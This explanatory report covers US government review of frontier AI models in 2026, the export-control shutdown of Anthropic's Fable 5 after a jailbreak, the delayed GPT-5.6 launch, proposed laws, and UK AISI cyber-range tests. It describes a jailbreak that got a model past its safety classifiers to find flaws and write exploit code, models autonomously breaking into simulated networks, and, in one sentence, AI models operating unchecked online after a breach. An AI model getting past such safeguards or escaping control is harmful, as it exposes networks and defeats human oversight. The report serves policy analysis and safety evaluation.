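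The government had to list the records it was withholding, and that list is the best documentary evidence so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It also includes a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, with discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and Justice Department lawyers. The government pointed to this draft when asked for records on the framework's legal basis.

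The other 28 records are messages to AI developers about which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is from 25 June, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. OpenAI limited GPT‑5.6 to selected partners the next day.

These messages also help settle an earlier dispute. In July CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a White House official responded that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because choosing a model's early users is different from approving its public release. But the list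 supports the sources' claim that the White House was choosing users.

One of the government's reasons for withholding the framework is hard to reconcile with an official's earlier statement. In the letter, the government cites exemptions including the one for classified information. But in August an unnamed White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework by telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would broadcast them. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified some or all of the framework later. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

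### How the NSA and CAISI divide the work

The order makes the NSA a lead agency and NIST an adviser, but the agencies seem to divide the work differently in practice. Curi's sources said the Commerce Department manages the reviews. The companies' customer lists go to the National Cyber Director's office, according to the government's letter, and one of the 28 messages to developers is a letter from the Commerce Department. No public document sets out the division of work, but a plausible reading is that CAISI deals with the developers day to day, the NSA applies the classified test, and the White House has the main say on partners.

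In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Broad access would help the NSA notice when an ordinary-looking model crosses the threshold, since it has to test a model to know that it is below the threshold. It would also give the agency access to many more models than the covered ones for which the order provides the 30 days.

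CAISI has worked with developers for longer than the NSA and can publish some of its work. The NSA has far more people and can compare a model's exploits with those it knows from real operations. CAISI has been evaluating models for two years, so VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models properly seems too strong. But CAISI's published tests measure how a model does on puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks, and the NSA may be better able to judge whether the same model could break into real networks, such as those of a foreign ministry or the Pentagon.

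VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, "like a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't give dates or sources for the models that the administration supposedly rejected or pulled back. "Pulled back" may refer to Anthropic's two models in June, a case that was already public. "Rejected" is harder to match with any public case. It could mean that officials blocked a release, or only that they asked a developer to fix something and resubmit the model.

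The claim fits poorly with the White House's statement in July that it doesn't approve releases. Two days after the article appeared, the NSA also denied that it was slowing AI, although it was responding to a related story about encryption research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei praised the cooperation between officials and companies, so the article doesn't read as an attack on the agency. Still, a claim about several unnamed models is too little to show that the government has a veto.

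### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title doesn't limit the accord to machines smarter than people.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire auditors before the standards are set. They can use the month to agree on contracts and access, but a serious audit would have to wait for the standards.

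The 30-day review examines what one model can do, while an audit could check whether a company follows its own rules, such as those on who can copy a model's weights. Curi's sources did not name Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX among the companies whose models the government had reviewed, so the accord may reach some companies that the review hasn't.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force behind these deadlines and also oversees the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly helped Clayton get the job. Clayton's co-chair is Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office and used to work in Silicon Valley. The task force has 120 days, which would end in late January if the count began when Trump signed the accord.

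Curi reports that the administration is divided over what the task force should do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. David Sacks, who advises Trump, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon worry that regulation would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor said AI regulation might be divided among several agencies, but that it was too early to know.

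Kupor opposes detailed legislation because it would assume "a static set of knowledge" about a technology that changes quickly. A threshold based on the best model of April 2026, for example, would have been out of date by that autumn. But Congress could require companies to submit to testing and let an agency set and update the threshold.

Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards could discipline companies as effectively as traditional regulation, because a company that hides a bad audit from its investors could face lawsuits under securities law. But securities law protects investors, not other victims, such as a hospital that loses its patient records to hackers. A company could also fully disclose a model's dangers to its investors and still release it.

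### Should the NSA set the test and also mark it?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert can notice it. For example, if the invented benchmark of 50 flaws included 15 that the model had already read about online, the model might pass the threshold by remembering the answers, and Larkspur would be unable to tell that the test was faulty. A benchmark with the wrong kinds of flaws could also miss a dangerous model.

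The best argument for a classified test is that developers could train on published tasks, by accident or on purpose, and a company that wanted to avoid review could aim for a score just under the threshold. The NSA may also be able to test models on real zero-days, which cannot have appeared in any model's training data and would be unsafe to publish. CAISI keeps some of its own tests private for similar reasons.

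The NSA could get a second opinion without giving up secrecy or expertise, however. The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or one of the centres run by MITRE, as assessors. Their staff already work on secret projects, and the centres don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and money, but expects this to be manageable because the centres already have the contracts, facilities and people.

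This would be a good way to catch technical mistakes, but it would do less to address the NSA's conflict of interest, which arises because the agency uses such models itself. Several of the proposed centres work for the NSA's parent department, so they might hesitate to conclude that the agency was setting the threshold to suit its own hackers. An assessor who also reported to Congress would be more convincing.

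Foreign developers have a further reason to be wary. Ropes & Gray notes that they would hand an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency for a secret evaluation, which may worry their own governments. American companies also risk exposing trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

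### Secret rules and unnamed partners

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that a lack of accountability over such an important technology would make the public lose trust in the government. Five Democratic senators had complained in August about decisions made out of public view. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, concedes that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns when it limited access to models in June, but warns that even justified interventions can do wider harm.

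Early access is worth a lot of money. A bank that gets Heron on 9 April can repair its systems a month before a competitor waiting for the public release, and a security company can build a product around it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration has a record of using regulation to reward and punish companies. No public evidence shows that it has chosen trusted partners that way, but without published criteria or a list of names, nobody could detect favouritism.

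The case for keeping the trusted partners' names secret is fairly strong. Foreign spies could use a published list to choose which few dozen companies to attack for a login to an unreleased model, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview partly through a contractor in April. The government also argues that the names come from developers' confidential customer lists. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but it suggests that the partners are mainly companies that already buy from the developer, which might leave out a small supplier of hospital software.

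None of this justifies keeping the criteria secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A spy would learn almost nothing from a rule such as "operates a power grid serving more than a million people", and a power company that had been left out could use it to ask why. The government's claim that it can't safely release any part of the seven-page framework is also hard to accept, because officials had already shown it to several companies and could have blacked out the sensitive passages.

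Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Some in the industry told Semafor that companies that hadn't been briefed might stay away because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Smaller developers were unhappy about the private rules, Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The title of Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) sums up the complaint. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around a 30-day review, while a competitor that doesn't know them may learn of the delay after promising customers a date.

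### Developers who stay out

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also relies on money that Congress had already approved, so it isn't clear who pays for the extra work.

The largest American developers have good reasons to participate. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements like this one to become the standard for judging companies, so a developer that stays out would look careless. Developers have also seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models at short notice, and might worry that if they refused a request for access, the government would compel them to provide it.

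Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that the framework exempts them (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The reporters noted that these models didn't yet match the best American ones. An exemption also spares small developers the cost of a review. But a check before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

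Officials told companies on 4 August that the administration was considering extending its AI framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The extension would cover American developers willing to take part, but probably not Chinese ones such as Z.ai.

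## Can the US government stop or delay a release?

In June 2026 the US government stopped one release and delayed another. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw both models from all customers. The controls relied on a disputed reading of export law, and the department lifted them on 30 June. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, which delayed the public launch by 13 days. Both cases came within weeks of Executive Order 14409, which contains a clause against mandatory licences.

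### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would probably still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). US and British government testers helped look for weaknesses. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, Freifeld reported.

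Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities in a piece of software. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to press reports cited in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

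The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but didn't describe the jailbreak. Within hours, Anthropic had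 switched both models off for everyone.

That Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

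By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more ordinary programming and debugging, and passes those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made several promises to the government as well:

- It will give officials expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
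- It will tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the June order.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The first promise partly continues the testing agreement Anthropic signed in 2024. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes persuaded officials.

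### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued from the start that weaker models could do the same thing. Its first statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its later statement also acknowledged the exploit code, which makes the jailbreak sound somewhat worse. But Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 could have got that particular help from another model.

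The government could reasonably worry about more than those particular flaws, because a trick that gets an easy task past the classifiers might, with some changes, get a harder one past them too. Sacks thought the jailbreak was serious and spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. In late July, Rasser was still unsure whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

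Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a shutdown over weak safeguards. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which CAISI may have formed only after the letter.

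Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A common scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than a rival company's alarm, but developers would be writing the criteria for when the government should worry about their own products.

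### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

US export law can apply to technology shared inside the country. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export.

Suppose the hypothetical company that makes the hospital program has an American owner and a Canadian programmer on a work visa, who both use Fable 5 through the company's account. Under the letter, the owner could keep using it but the programmer could not. Anthropic would see only requests from one account, some of them sent automatically by the company's software. It had no reliable way to check in real time who was behind each request.

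The rule exempted foreigners who live permanently in the United States, so even a passport check would have wrongly excluded some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that customers might have to stop their internal tools and AI agents from passing foreign employees' requests to a controlled model.

With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a system for verified American customers, but the order took effect immediately. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could keep some of the researchers needed to fix a model from working on it.

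### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. These letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get a controlled item.

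Whether these grounds are enough depends partly on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| Supposed export | Argument for control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as exploits | The rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items | Most answers are harmless, and the letter covered whole models |
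| Any use of the model | A user might get dangerous answers if the safeguards fail | Export rules have not traditionally covered software that people use remotely |

The third possibility comes closest to what the letter did, but it has the weakest legal support. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. This suggests that members didn't think the bureau already had that power.

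Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that is very hard for people to read. Giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States can be a deemed export, but the rules exclude object code, even though an expert can, with effort, work backwards from it to the source. Fable 5 users get even less, since they see neither kind of code.

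The Commerce Department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. That danger is real, as Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers suggest. But it comes from collecting a model's outputs on a mass scale, so it would justify limiting the volume of outputs much better than it would justify banning one Canadian programmer.

The order's scope is also a problem, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries and the order also covered Britain and Canada. The Export Control Reform Act describes an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying emerging technologies. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked on 18 June whether the department had followed that process. Kessler later confirmed that there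 had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed" letter didn't require one. That doesn't settle whether the department can use such a letter to avoid the process.

A defender of the order could point out that even Mayer Brown, which has doubts about the law, accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. They could also argue that a ban limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade, because those countries' spies can open accounts from elsewhere, such as Canada. And while the government can lift a licence requirement within weeks, as it did here, it can't take back an exploit that a spy already has.

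Anthropic had also publicly warned how dangerous the underlying model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

This is a good argument for having some kind of emergency power, but a weaker one for the claim that Congress gave the Commerce Department this one. It also doesn't explain why the rule is based on nationality, since a spy who can pose as a Canadian could also pose as an American. Rozenshtein called the department's authority plausible, but that was before the full letter became public. He also thought a blanket ban would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards really were inadequate.

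Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June. The company argued that the order went beyond every law the government could rely on. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, the courts may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

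### The delay to GPT‑5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT‑5.6 with the administration since before the Anthropic shutdown. A source told Axios that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

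The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). If OpenAI always followed that feedback, the two descriptions amount to much the same thing.

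OpenAI wrote in its launch post that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. The company said it had agreed to the process because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media. By OpenAI's own tests, GPT‑5.6 was below the company's "Critical" level for hacking, so its own rules alone would not have required it to hold the model back because of its hacking abilities.

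CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." But OpenAI also said it had received a green light, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Altman didn't specify the changes. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next one to go more smoothly.

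### Is this a licensing system?

Under an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, a company needs permission before selling a product, and the law sets out what the company must show to get that permission. The two cases in June had some of these features.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT‑5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company legally need permission? | Yes, from 12 to 30 June, to give foreign nationals access | No |
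| What could happen if it went ahead anyway? | Criminal and civil penalties | Nothing stated, but a similar letter was possible |
| Was there a public standard to meet? | No | No |
| Who had access in the meantime? | From 26 June, organisations on the Commerce Department's list, and only to Mythos 5 | Partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government |
| What ended the restriction? | The department withdrew it | OpenAI launched after more tests and talks |

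The administration says that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing is voluntary. This accurately describes the executive order. OpenAI could legally have launched GPT‑5.6 without limits on 26 June, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market. Officials have also undercut the claim. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

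"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what these two companies faced in June and July, because they had strong reasons to wait for the government's agreement, whatever the executive order said. But the phrase suggests a more orderly process than there was. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that even the administration didn't seem to know.

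The framework that officials finished in August may have answered that question, but they haven't published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the journal Lawfare in October, Adam Conner (2026) still called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner, of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, could not tell which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

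### Fears of favouritism

The shutdown came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and some critics saw it as further punishment. The libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who works there, as saying that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which made the accusation harder for the government to rebut.

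The restrictions on GPT‑5.6 are evidence against that theory, because they show that the government would also hold back a company it wasn't fighting. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from them that Anthropic had not been singled out. Still, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with penalties after its own. OpenAI's earlier cooperation may explain the difference, as may the fact that its model wasn't yet on sale. Hostility to Anthropic could also have played a part, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it did.

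In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that a president can use this power without published rules or a court's review. He imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart.

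### Should Congress create a real approval system?

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, under a law with clear and fair procedures. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing two days before the Commerce Department's letter. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other risks.

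Rasser describes in more detail how such a law might work. A new agency, built around CAISI, would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If somebody reported an acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary remedy. The order would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days. Remedies would range from a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat to national security. Companies could challenge the agency in court.

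If the agency had received Amazon's report when Anthropic received the letter, it would have had until the evening of 15 June under these rules to check the report. It could have tried the same task on other models, as Anthropic did. If Anthropic's results had held up, the agency would probably have ordered a patch and left the model on sale. If the agency had found a way to unlock much more dangerous abilities, it could have restricted the model and would have had evidence for the decision.

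A lack of money and staff is an obstacle. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. Another worry is that companies would gain influence over the agency meant to control them. Rasser replies that this danger already exists, because a company whose chief executive could reach a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. He proposes safeguards including fixed terms for the agency's leaders and funding from Congress instead of fees from developers.

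The executive order could supply one part of such a system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order creates a government test for dangerous abilities, which any mandatory scheme would need, but rules out using the test for that purpose. Because the test covers only hacking, Congress would have to widen it to meet Amodei's proposal.

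Others oppose government approval in any form. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that can block a developer's revenue can demand almost anything in exchange for approval. The first demands might be sensible safety measures, but later ones could cover what political content a model may produce. Court review and published findings would reduce this danger, but a company that needs an answer within days may give in rather than sue.

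The institute would keep testing voluntary. That avoids the pressure, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute in June. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5 voluntarily, and the dispute began when someone found a problem after the launch. Opponents of approval still need to explain what the government should do if a developer refuses to fix a very dangerous model that millions of people are using.

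The First Amendment could also complicate government attempts to stop or delay a release. It is unsettled whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing scheme for them should include the usual protections for speech regardless. This would matter most for open-weight models.

### Bills before Congress

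The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the legal question by extending export controls to remote use of controlled technology. It was still pending when Mayer Brown described it at the end of June. The bill would give a future order like Lutnick's a stronger legal basis, but authority over remote use alone doesn't set a standard for deciding which models are too dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act grew out of a different fear, that AI models could escape human control. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued for the act by citing the breach at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Lieu had also signed the June letter that questioned the legal basis for shutting down Anthropic's models. The two positions are consistent,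 since he can want the government to have the power to shut models down and still want Congress to decide who may use it.

Conner regards Lieu's bill and the Frontier Act as early attempts to deal with these problems. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, as long as the government discloses them, courts can review them and Congress can overturn them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and colleagues started on their own AI legislation on 4 June, two days after the executive order, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Obernolte also signed the letter to Lutnick, so at least one Republican shares the Democrats' doubts about governing AI by private letter. At Kessler's hearing in July, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.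 Kessler said he didn't believe that more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Releases since the summer

OpenAI paused GPT‑6 Astra in early August after the model triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. It began a phased release on 3 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, referred to a US government review of the model, which Constantin (2026) described as voluntary in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

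Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI pulled another release at the end of September because of security worries, which probably also delayed GPT‑6.1. In November, OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra directly to ordinary subscribers. GPT‑5.6 was much less capable at hacking, yet OpenAI had first released it to a short list of partners in June. Either officials had become more comfortable with OpenAI's safeguards, or they had finished their checks before the public heard about GPT‑6.2 Astra.

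Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Fable 5.2 is available to the public. The Commerce Department isn't publicly known to have sent any developer another letter like the one of 12 June. That could mean the voluntary process works, or that developers now make the changes officials want before they announce a model, and outsiders would have difficulty telling which.

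## What are other governments doing?

Most governments can neither build a frontier model nor order an American company to hold one back. Britain has gained some influence by testing the models and publishing many of the results. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended simulated network, and in December that two OpenAI models could break into a much better protected one. The European Union has imposed legal duties on developers, and in November France won support from governments and companies for voluntary promises. China says it opposes hacking and plans new AI safety rules, while its companies keep publishing models that are good at hacking.

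### How UK AISI tests hacking

UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's technology ministry. Its simplest hacking tests are puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

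Each puzzle tests a single skill. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem said that puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and that they left out the monitoring that real defenders do. UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

In a range based on the hypothetical hospital program, exploiting the missing length check would only give the model control of the computer that receives scanned letters. The model would still have to find the patient records, get a login that opens them, and try something else when a login fails. The testers decide beforehand what counts as success, such as copying a particular record. They can also count the steps each model completes to help compare models that all fail.

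UK AISI's first ranges had no active defenders, meaning people or software that notice an intruder and respond. Success on such a range shows that a model can find a route through a network and follow it to the end. It doesn't show whether the model could do so unnoticed, because setting off alarms carries no penalty and the model has no reason to avoid it.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

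In April, UK AISI used a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute had deliberately left a route for models to find. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack a power station.

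AISI reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT‑5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six may partly be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

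UK AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. In February it estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

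UK AISI thinks much of models' hacking skill is a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a government can't do much to slow the growth of that skill by asking developers not to teach their models to hack.

By the end of the year the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Nobody deliberately built in a route for attackers. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network by recovering the administrator's password in scrambled form. The testers gave it this goal and no further help.

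| OpenAI model | Public release | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 9 July | None | – | – |
| GPT‑6 Astra | 3 September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | 17 November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9 explained in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that a twelfth run of GPT‑6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. The five-hour break-in that made the headlines was GPT‑6.2 Astra's fastest run and cost about $50. People spent five months building the range, not attacking it, though some reports contrasted that time with the five hours. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same network.

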